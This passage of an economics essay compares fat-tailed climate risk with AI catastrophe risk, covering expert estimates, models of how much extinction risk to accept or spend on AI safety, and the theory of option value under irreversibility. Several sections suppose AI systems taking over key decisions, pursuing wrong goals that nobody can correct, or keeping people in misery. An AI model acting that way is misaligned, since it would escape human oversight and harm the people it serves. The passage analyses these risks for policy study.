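But the argument could apply to every danger whose probability nobody knows, not only to warming. Dethier points out that preventing a climate catastrophe is worth less if something else is likely to destroy civilisation first. The hazard-rate models show the same effect, since a small cut in a large risk adds very little to the time civilisation can expect to survive. Governments also have limited money to spend on all these threats. An analysis that gives warming a fat tail and leaves out nuclear war could therefore recommend the wrong policy even if its climate estimates were right.

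## Whether AI catastrophe is a fat-tailed risk

Climate economists mentioned machines when they argued about fat tails. In 2009 Weitzman put "runaway computer systems" on a short list of disasters that might rival the worst climate change, along with asteroids, pandemics and strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. A year later Nordhaus ended a paper on tail events with examples ranging from earthquakes to "robotic enslavement". Neither estimated the probability of a disaster caused by machines. AI researchers and forecasters have since given many estimates, some of which make AI look at least as dangerous as extreme warming. But a large probability of disaster doesn't make a fat tail, and a single outcome that nobody survives has to be analysed with different arithmetic from the dismal theorem's.

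### Why Weitzman put climate first

Weitzman admitted that ranking climate above the other disasters might be "little more than raw intuition", and defended it with only two comparisons. He worried less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, and few of them could take over the wild. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often large ones have struck. On his figures, warming of more than 20°C within two centuries was thousands of times as likely as a civilisation-ending impact. Theory or experience thins the tail of both these risks, but people have little of either for extreme warming.

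Weitzman did not apply this reasoning to computers, but it gives no grounds for worrying more about climate than about them. There is no record of past machine takeovers from which to estimate a frequency, and no natural precedent. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes an early critique in which Nordhaus lists runaway computers and enslavement by robots alongside alien invaders and rogue weeds. He suggests that such dangers may be even more uncertain than warming, because biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics. Nordhaus meant this as an argument against the dismal theorem, since anyone who accepted the theorem would have to fear everything on the list without limit.

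In *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) compared climate change with seven other worst cases. They put the chance of a strangelet disaster at no more than 0.002 percent. They said much the same of robots that reproduce and take over the world, noting that this had never happened and that, if forced to give a probability, they would call it "very, very small". They put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C, which they considered an indisputable catastrophe, at about 10 percent. They also put climate first because existing efforts fell further short of what was needed than for the other dangers, and because the distant past shows the effects of high carbon dioxide. When the air last held as much carbon dioxide as it did in 2015, over three million years ago, seas were up to 20 metres higher.

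The 10 percent is now probably too high, because scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. The argument from precedent has a more serious flaw, because it counts the lack of experience with robots as reassurance, while in Weitzman's theory a lack of experience fattens the tail. Comparing efforts to reduce the two risks would not have strengthened the case for worrying more about climate than about AI either. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and billions on making AI more capable.

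### What experts estimate now

The estimates come from several kinds of source. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts and the public statements of well-known people, many of them from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

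| Who | How the number arose | Probability of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Survey, several wordings | Median 5% or 10%, mean above 10% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site (March 2026) | Pooled forecasts of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | Forecasts | 0.38% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher (2020) | Personal judgement in a book | About 10% |
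| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Public statements | Below 0.01% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Public statements | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Public statements | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Public statements | Above 95% |

The highest figure is nearly 10,000 times the lowest. Some of this gap arises because the questions cover different periods and only some count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Incentives differ too. Forecasters on Metaculus are not penalized for being too optimistic about extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. But much of the disagreement is real. Growiec and Prettner cite work from 2025 which found that the disagreement partly reflects how familiar experts are with the arguments of AI safety researchers, and that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those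 who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

Even people who give the same number may disagree about why. Growiec and Prettner break the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within the period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. p₄ is the chance that goals that start out right later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50 percent gets 19 percent overall. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but puts takeover and bad initial goals at 30 percent each and later failure at 50 percent, gets about 20 percent. The first person should mostly want to know whether the technology is coming, and the second how to keep it under control. Growiec and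 Prettner chose these values as illustrations, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts need a list of possible events before they can assign probabilities. Climate scientists have measurable quantities such as temperature and sea level, and models that turn them into probabilities. For advanced AI, there are many possible disasters that nobody has thought of. The paper proposes a method based on terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. One team would write AI scenarios in similar detail, and independent underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This could expose hidden assumptions and make vague fears easier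 to judge, but it can't show the total probability of the scenarios that nobody has written.

### A tail and a single outcome

The dismal theorem depends on an endless series of ever worse outcomes, in which the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Extinction is a single outcome, with no worse outcomes beyond it to add to the expected loss. If it has probability p and causes a loss L, the expected loss is p × L, which is finite whenever L is.

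Nordhaus offers a way to check whether a tail controls a decision. Suppose a building code bans houses within 100 metres of a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners redo the analysis for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, then in ten thousand. If the safe distance soon stops changing, still rarer earthquakes don't affect the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and beyond, the tail dominates and no best policy exists. Including human extinction in an analysis may change the decision completely, but extending the analysis further into the tail would not change it again.

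Compared with the original dismal theorem, this is a difference in kind, since no choice of numbers turns one outcome into an endless series. The difference disappears once Weitzman adds a floor to consumption. Everything below the floor then becomes a single catastrophe with a finite cost, and his formula for what people should give up to prevent it, pλ / (1 + pλ), works for any cause of extinction. The calculation for AI therefore starts where Weitzman's argument about climate ended up. With η at 2, the formula gives these shares of consumption for four of the probabilities in the table above:

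| Probability of extinction | Survival valued at λ = 100 | Survival valued at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.38% | 28% | 79% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

These figures are the most that people should pay to remove the risk entirely, which no one knows how to do. The answer is no longer infinite, but it still ranges from 1 to 99 percent. For climate, the uncertain inputs included the shape of the damage curve at temperatures nobody has observed. For AI, they are the probability of catastrophe and the value of survival, and experts disagree more about the probability than economists do about the value.

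Losses from AI disasters short of extinction may still have a fat tail. Cyberattacks, financial failures and engineered diseases come in many sizes, and Carpenter and colleagues model them as an insurer would, with a rate at which disasters occur and a distribution for the loss from each. If that distribution has a fat tail, a long run of small incidents is a poor guide to the average loss. Insurers face the same problem with hurricanes, so this part of AI risk differs from familiar catastrophes only in degree.

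Loss of control is less simple than extinction because people might survive it, comfortably or in misery. Growiec and Prettner give both permanent disempowerment and extinction a value of zero. This lets them treat the two as a single outcome in their calculations, but it assumes that the differences between these futures do not matter.

### Where unlimited losses could return

The finite answer depends on L being finite, and on some ethical views it is not. On a total view, the loss from extinction includes the welfare of everyone who would otherwise have lived. In the standard models, this means subtracting population growth from the discount rate. With a discount rate of 3 percent and population growth of 1 percent, a future of constant welfare per person is worth 50 years of present welfare instead of 33, so the loss is larger but still finite. Growiec and Prettner point out that without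 discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, while any future that ends has finite value. Avoiding even a tiny risk of extinction is then worth more than any finite benefit.

A constant background risk removes that infinity. If other dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the expected future is 10,000 years long. But nobody knows the background risk, and that uncertainty can bring back a fat tail. Suppose each doubling of the number of future people is half as likely to be reached as the last. Every doubling then adds the same amount to the expected total, which grows without limit. Physics presumably limits the number of future people, but the expected total would then depend heavily on that limit, much as Weitzman's result depended on the floor under consumption. This fat tail is in the size of the future that extinction would destroy,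 so it would exist whether the cause was AI or an asteroid.

Outcomes worse than extinction more directly challenge the idea that extinction is the largest possible loss. If AI systems kept people alive in misery, the harm would grow with the number of people, the length of time and the depth of the suffering, none of which has an obvious maximum. Such outcomes could form a fat tail in the strict sense, though nobody knows how fast their probabilities fall as the harm grows. The economic models of AI catastrophe exclude them by assumption. Jones sets the value of death at zero and that of life above zero, and Growiec and Prettner never let consumption fall below the level at which life is worth as much as death. Including these outcomes would require a different model rather than new parameter values in an existing one.

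The speed of AI progress may also have a long tail. In the earlier example, AI does all the research and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. After five years, the software is 12 times better if the returns to research, r, are 0.75, 32 times better if r is 1, and about 180 times better if r is 1.25. If r is 1.5, the formula reaches infinity within the five years. Equal steps in r have very unequal effects, just as equal errors in climate feedbacks do in Roe and Baker's formula. In practice, each round of improvement takes some minimum time, which keeps the result finite, but the uncertainty is still skewed toward faster progress.

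If extinction is the worst that can happen, a long tail in the speed of AI progress does not produce a long tail in harm. Suppose fast progress exposes people to a total hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Ten times the hazard raises this to nearly 100 percent, and a hundred times adds almost nothing more. Uncertainty about speed therefore matters mainly when progress is fast enough to be dangerous but slow enough that people might still cope. The benefits of fast progress have no such ceiling unless the value of consumption has one.

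### Losing consumption and losing lives

Most models of catastrophe, including Weitzman's, describe a fall in consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths need separate treatment because a fall in consumption takes a little welfare from everyone, while death takes all of it from part of the population.

In the AI models, a 5 percent risk of death is much worse than losing 5 percent of consumption every year, because of the value placed on life. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times average consumption. A 5 percent risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing about 30 percent of a year's consumption for every year of life at stake.

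Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption in this way. They find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption, partly because a pandemic may also bring an economic slump. The threat of pandemics also makes it more valuable to avoid other losses of consumption, because the survivors would still need an economy. In the hazard models where catastrophe ends everything, one great danger instead makes it less worthwhile to prevent others.

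The same distinction limits how useful the value of a statistical life is for assessing AI risk. In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person faces the same risk. Jones notes that many people feel the first is worse. One possible reason, from Growiec and Prettner, is that families and societies can replace individuals who die but not all of humanity. Estimates based on individual risks are therefore probably too low for anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

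### What faster growth is worth

Warming has very few benefits to offset its damage. Burning fossil fuels is useful, but other sources can supply energy, and the models treat the cost of switching as a limited share of output. With AI, the same system that might kill everyone might also make people far richer and cure their diseases. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

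Jones asks how long people should go on using such a system. If it raises consumption by a rate g each year and has a probability δ of ending the world, they should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today and rises as they get richer. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, people should stop once v reaches 10. If η is 1, v rises so slowly that this takes 40 years, which gives the one in three risk of Jones's earlier example. If η is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4 percent. If η is 3, the total risk is 2 percent. Jones chose the yearly risk only as an illustration and calls it "completely made up".

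At a risk of 2 percent a year, people should never start, whatever η is, because the expected loss is 2 percent of 6 years of consumption, or 12 percent of a year's consumption, which already exceeds the 10 percent gain. Poorer people would choose differently. If η is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept the 2 percent risk until their consumption reached 86 percent of the average. A single figure for the risk humanity should accept therefore leaves out the conflict between people who have much to lose and people who have much to gain.

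In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is continued growth of 2 percent and a life expectancy of 100 years. In the "Longer lives" case, AI also doubles life expectancy.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
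| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If η is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. This reverses Weitzman's dismal theorem, because an unlimited gain, rather than an unlimited loss, now outweighs everything finite. Jones finds the conclusion unappealing and prefers an η above 1, which limits how much consumption can add to welfare. With η at 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7 percent.

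That ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. When the death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, Jones's discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a future of constant welfare is worth 67 years instead of 50. That gain alone justifies a 25 percent risk of losing everything. Giving the distant future more weight can favour either taking the risk or avoiding it. If people discount the future much less, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent with longer lives, but falls to about 3 percent without them when η is 2.

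The higher limits rest on the assumption that people must either accept the risk from AI now or live with present death rates for ever. If medicine would lengthen lives anyway, or if AI could do so later at less risk, people would gain much less by accepting the risk now. The higher limits also depend on counting extra years for future people as equal to the lives of people alive today, which someone facing a one in four chance of death might reject.

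Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter answer. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent and that the discount rate is 3 percent. If η is 1.5, which they consider realistic, they find that people should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, or certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. The two limits are equivalent because, discounted at 3 percent a year, a disaster 196 years away counts for 0.28 percent of one today. The acceptable immediate risk is about 45 percent if η is 1 and about 0.001 percent if η is 2.

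The last figure is thousands of times lower than the 4.9 percent that Jones gives for the same η. The gap comes from the value of life assumed in each model. Faster growth can't explain it, since that makes AI more attractive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth no more than death. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If their model used six, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. Their conclusion that society should refuse almost any risk rests on a value of life far above what people's choices reveal. That value does not follow from ordinary attitudes to risk, though someone might defend it on ethical grounds, as the worth of a civilisation.

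### How much to spend on lowering the risk

If companies will build advanced AI regardless, the remaining decision is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones's 2025 paper values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5 percent of national income annually, even without giving any weight to future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

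Willingness to pay justifies spending only if the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1 percent, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, compared with 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8 percent figure to 29.5 percent.

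Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range for the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the available measures did too little. For example, if safety spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main case, even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, closer to what surveyed researchers say, the average rose to 20.7 percent, but the best level was still zero in one run in eight.

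Growiec and Prettner calculate only what people would be willing to pay, and their figures are higher still. Even with η at 1, where people tolerate the most risk, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would be worth up to 87.5 percent of consumption every year. Much of this value comes from the wealth that Growiec and Prettner expect AI to bring if it goes well, since extinction would destroy that too. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Jones's results support the direction of that conclusion for most plausible inputs, but they also show that it requires evidence that extra money would reduce risk. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars of research produces, and in Jones's model, changing that number can lower the best level of spending from a sixth of the economy to zero.

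## Irreversibility and the value of keeping options open

In Jones's calculations, the odds of disaster are fixed at the start and people choose once. In practice, governments can often put off a decision and learn more in the meantime. Since 1974, economists have had a theory of what such a delay is worth. It shows that ordinary cost-benefit analysis understates the case for waiting when a step cannot be undone and better information is on the way.

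### Deciding as if it were now or never

Two papers made this argument in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they do not mind risk.

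The usual method approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This treats a decision not to build now as a decision never to build. But a government that keeps a forest this year can still build a road through it later, once it knows more about what the forest is worth. If it cuts the forest down now, it can't act on what it learns later.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983) give an example of such knowledge in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico due for development. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, but the wild plant is a perennial. A successful hybrid could save American farmers about $150 a hectare on 28 million hectares, or roughly $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural, but nobody could have included even a conjecture in a cost-benefit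 analysis before the discovery.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a project pays 2 in the first period. In the second, it either pays 10 or loses 12, with equal chance, which averages −1. Going ahead now is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and never going ahead is worth 0, so the project should go ahead under the usual method.

Now suppose the planner learns between the two periods how the project would turn out. A planner who waits gives up the 2, but then goes ahead only if the project will pay 10. Half the time the planner gets 10 and half the time nothing, so waiting is worth 5, which is 4 more than going ahead immediately.

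If the truth did not come out, waiting would be worth 0. The planner would still face an average of −1 in the second period and would leave the project alone. The difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, here 5 − 0 = 5, is the quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, interprets it as a value of information that depends on not having gone ahead yet. In symbols,

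quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where B is the second-period payoff. In the first term the planner chooses after learning B, and in the second the planner has to choose on the basis of its average. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. A planner who ignores learning values development at 1 and waiting at 0, and so goes ahead. A tax of 5 lowers the value of development to −4, so the planner waits, which is the right decision. Fisher and Hanemann add that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit, unlike the pleasure people take in a landscape. An analysis that allows for learning already includes it, so adding it would count it twice.

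A positive quasi-option value does not always mean that people should wait. If the project paid 7 in the first period instead of 2, the quasi-option value would still be 5, but going ahead would be worth 6. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual.

### Two other kinds of option value

The prefix "quasi" distinguishes the idea from an older one. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that "option value" first meant something that arises from risk aversion, involves no learning over time and can be negative. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. The planner in the example cares only about averages and still does better by waiting. If nobody could ever learn more about the project, the quasi-option value would be zero,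 but a risk-averse planner might still refuse the project because it could end in a total loss of 10.

The other idea comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in 1994 likened an investment opportunity to a financial option. Their option value is the best a firm can do if it may invest now or later, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In the example, this is 5 − 1 = 4.

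*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) sets out how the two measures differ. Fisher argued that they are equivalent, but Fisher's proof cancels the value of going ahead now from both sides of a subtraction, which works only if going ahead now is not the best choice on either side. In the example, going ahead now is the best choice when the planner cannot learn, so the measures differ.

| Quantity | What it compares | Value in the example |
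|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Going ahead now, and never going ahead | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with learning, and waiting without it | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without learning, and never going ahead | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | The best choice if waiting and learning are possible, and the best choice if it is now or never | 5 − 1 = 4 |

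Traeger shows that people should go ahead now only if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together come to less than the net present value. If they use the Dixit-Pindyck measure instead, they should wait whenever that measure is positive and otherwise follow the usual net present value rule.

The simple option value is zero in the example above, but leaving it out can lead to mistakes in other cases. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal chance, and people can start it now or one period later. If costs and returns a period later count for 90 percent as much, the net present value of starting now is 1 and the quasi-option value is 0.45. Comparing only these two would favour starting now. But the simple option value is 0.9, so waiting is worth 1.35 in total, more than starting now.

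### What the argument requires

The OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis names uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as the three ingredients of quasi-option value. Waiting is the better choice only if the information also comes in time and waiting does not itself close off an option. The first example shows what happens when these conditions fail.

If the planner could cancel the project after one period at no cost, going ahead would be worth 7, because the planner would collect the 2 and then keep the project only if it was good. Waiting would still be worth 5. The two would be equal if cancelling cost 4. If it cost more than that, waiting would be better even though the project wasn't strictly irreversible.

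Information is useful only if it can change the decision. Suppose the planner gets a forecast instead of the truth. If the forecast is right 75 percent of the time, waiting is worth 2.25. At 64 percent, waiting is worth no more than going ahead. Below 55 percent, waiting is worth nothing, because even a favourable forecast would not persuade the planner to start.

The longer information takes to arrive, the more the planner gives up by waiting for it. If the project pays 2 in every period until the information arrives, going ahead is worth 3 when it takes two periods and 5 when it takes three. If it takes more than three periods, the planner should go ahead rather than wait, even though the information would be just as useful when it arrived.

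Waiting can also destroy something. If a rival might take over the site in the meantime, the planner should wait only if the chance of that is below 80 percent. If the delay itself does lasting damage, waiting loses its advantage once the damage reaches 4. In that case both choices are irreversible, so advice to keep options open is no longer useful.

All this assumes learning by waiting, in which information comes with time. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and concede that their conclusions hold only for it. In learning by doing, which they call dependent learning, information comes only from carrying out the project. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where companies may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell.

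In the numerical example, a planner who can learn only by doing gains nothing by waiting, but may be able to start small. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full size would reveal the truth but could not be undone. It would bring in 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the planner would expand it to full size if the news was good, and would lose 1.2 if the news was bad. The trial is worth 0.2 + 5 − 0.6 = 4.6, nearly as much as waiting for free information. A half-size trial is worth 3. If only the whole project reveals the truth, going ahead is worth 1, as before.

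When people can learn only by doing, the size of the smallest informative trial matters most. Fisher and Hanemann thought this kind of learning was rare in conservation, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down, but they considered whether learning required doing an empirical question for each case.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Emitting greenhouse gases resembles developing a wilderness, because the gases stay in the air for a long time and people can't quickly take them back if scientists later find that warming is worse than expected. But money spent on cutting emissions may also be impossible to recover if warming turns out to be mild. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the examples of power companies that have to install scrubbers and firms that have to scrap working machines. Ordinary cost-benefit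 analysis ignores both problems, so it may be biased in either direction.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between emitting less now to avoid irreversible damage and investing less now in pollution control that people may later regret. According to Pindyck's summary of this and an earlier model by Kolstad, faster learning calls for lower emissions now if people can recover the cost of a policy. If they cannot recover part of it, the effect can go either way.

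In Pindyck's own model, the sunk costs of policy outweigh the irreversibility of environmental damage. A government can spend $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of the accumulated pollutant does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the stock disappears annually. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so it passes a standard cost-benefit test. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton each year.

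Pindyck then lets the damage per ton rise or fall at random by around 20 percent a year. The government should now wait to act until the damage reaches $32 per ton. At $20, acting at once yields a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the random changes are twice as large, the threshold rises to about $60.

The reason is that, in Pindyck's model, adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. Even if none of the pollution ever disappeared, uncertainty would still nearly double the threshold at which the government should act, from about $11 to $21.

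Pindyck admits that treating the entire cost of a policy as sunk may be extreme. A government can relax a carbon tax, and firms stop paying it at once. Pindyck's model also leaves out catastrophes. He discusses another model in which pollution raises the chance of a catastrophe, and dismisses the effect as merely a higher discount rate. But people who can lower the hazard rate by emitting less have a further reason to act early, as in the models that followed Cropper's.

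Which of the two irreversibilities matters more therefore depends on what people are likely to regret. The persistence of greenhouse gases matters if people may later want to remove more carbon dioxide than they can, and sunk costs matter if they may want to recover money already spent.

### Why learning does not always favour caution

Even if sunk costs were zero, expecting better information later might be a reason to emit more now. In the problems that Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied, a decision today affects the future only by removing options. Emissions also do damage directly, and people who expect to know more later can limit that damage then.

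Suppose that in each of two periods, emitting an amount x brings a benefit of x − x²/2, so people who ignored the damage would emit 1. If X is the total emitted over both periods, the damage is θX²/2, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If people will never learn θ, their best plan is to emit 0.2 in each period. If they will learn it after the first period, they should emit 0.33 in the first period, then 1 in the second if emissions are harmless (θ = 0) and nothing if they are harmful (θ = 4).

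Irreversibility still reduces how much people should emit at the start. If they could remove gas from the air in the second period, with costs given by the same formula, they should initially emit 0.43. Because they can't, they should emit only 0.33. But this reduction is smaller than the increase from being able to respond to the news.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general test for such problems. Better information spreads out people's later beliefs without changing their average. The test depends on how the future harm from one more unit emitted today varies with those beliefs. People should emit less now if learning raises the average harm, and more if learning lowers it. In the example, at first-period emissions of 0.2, one more unit causes harm of 0.8 if people never learn. If they do learn, it causes harm of either 0 or 0.96, averaging 0.48.

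*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's conditions for a clear answer. Times Higher Education reported the research as showing that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and that raising them might even be beneficial. That goes too far, because although learning raises the best level of emissions in the example from 0.2 to 0.33, people who ignored the damage would emit three times the higher figure.

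Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that whether economics supports the precautionary principle can also depend on people's attitudes to consumption. The 1992 Rio Declaration states the principle as a rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on their total consumption.

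Better information has two effects in this model. It lets people choose more wisely later, which makes them better off on average and less worried about consuming now. It also makes their later exposure to the risk depend on the news, so the future becomes more variable, and prudent people respond by consuming less now. Prudence here measures how strongly people save in response to a riskier future.

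The second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. With the standard utility function, this requires relative risk aversion, η, to be below 1. If η is 1, the prospect of learning changes nothing, and if η is above 1, people should consume more of the suspect product now. Gollier and colleagues prove that for utility functions outside the broad family that includes the standard one, which effect is larger always depends on the details of the risk.

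They then added irreversibility, so that people could not reduce the amount of toxic product faster than it decays. In a numerical case with η at 0.5, the two possible outcomes start out equally likely, and later news shifts the odds to 70:30 in favour of one of them. The prospect of this news lowers present consumption from 10 to 4, and irreversibility lowers it further, to below 2. With η at 2, irreversibility encourages caution but the other effects discourage it, so more information can either lower or raise consumption.

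Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original argument. They hold that the condition in Gollier and colleagues' paper is sufficient but not necessary, so irreversibility may favour caution even where the condition fails. They accept that the argument fails if people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In their simulations of saving, this reluctance, rather than risk aversion, caused the failures.

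This case, which Narain and colleagues call somewhat special, is normal in climate economics. In the standard utility function, strong reluctance to shift consumption between periods means an η above 1, and Barrage and Nordhaus use 1.5. So in a climate model with ordinary settings, the prospect of better science is not necessarily a reason to cut emissions further today. The argument for cuts then has to rest on the expected damage and on how likely people are to wish they could take emissions back.

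### Permanence and losses that nothing can replace

In one sense every decision is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time, so Fisher and Krutilla ask whether people can repair or offset the consequences. A firm that builds too large a factory can't get its money back, but the loss hardly matters to society. The death of one animal is permanent too, but few people worry about it if the species survives. They worry more about the death of the last breeding pair, because it makes the species extinct.

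The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Worst-Case Scenarios* has a chapter on irreversibility, distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is a loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something that no amount of money or other goods could adequately replace.

The geysers of Yellowstone National Park illustrate both kinds of loss. Fisher and Krutilla point out that a decision to protect them is reversible, since a legislature can repeal the law and allow the hot water to be used to generate electricity. Using the water would eventually stop the geysers, and no technology could bring them back, so the decision to use it would be a loss of flexibility. Whether it would also be a loss without compensation depends on what people value. Visitors who want an afternoon outdoors might be content with another park. For those who value the geysers as a work of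 nature, an artificial one would be like a forged painting, which, however good the copy, loses most of its price once buyers know it is a forgery.

Quasi-option value can be large even when nothing irreplaceable is at stake, as when a firm is unsure whether anyone will buy what its new factory makes. It can also be zero when nothing could compensate for the loss. If everyone already knew exactly what the geysers meant to them, nobody would learn anything by waiting, but destroying the geysers would be just as serious.

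A loss of the second kind doesn't have to be physically permanent. An ancient forest may grow back centuries after loggers clear it, but the regrowth doesn't help the generations who live without it. Hysteresis can delay recovery further.

The formulas for quasi-option value put every outcome on a single scale, so a gain of 12 makes up for a loss of 12. This assumption fails if no gain can make up for a particular loss, and assigning that loss a larger negative value doesn't fix the problem. An infinite negative value would rule out any project with the slightest chance of causing the loss, the conclusion that Nordhaus's asteroid example made look absurd. People accept small risks to things they consider irreplaceable, as when a museum lends out a painting, but the theory of option value provides no threshold for when such a risk is too large.

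## What waiting would be worth in AI development

The case for waiting to learn requires that the result is uncertain, the step is hard to undo, information will arrive without anyone taking the step, and waiting does not close off some other option. AI clearly meets the first condition, since experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. The other three hold for only some parts of AI development.

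### What people could not take back

Extinction would be irreversible in both senses Sunstein distinguishes, because it would end all flexibility and nothing could compensate for it. A permanent loss of control would end flexibility by definition. Whether anything could compensate for that loss depends on how people would live afterwards and how much they value governing themselves.

The theory is about steps that people can take or postpone, rather than outcomes like these. One such step is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once others have copied the weights, the developer can't recall the copies or control how people use them. This closely resembles cutting down the forest in the original economic argument. A company that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, after more testing. Being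 unable to withdraw the weights hardly matters for a weak model, but it matters a great deal if someone later finds that the model can do something dangerous.

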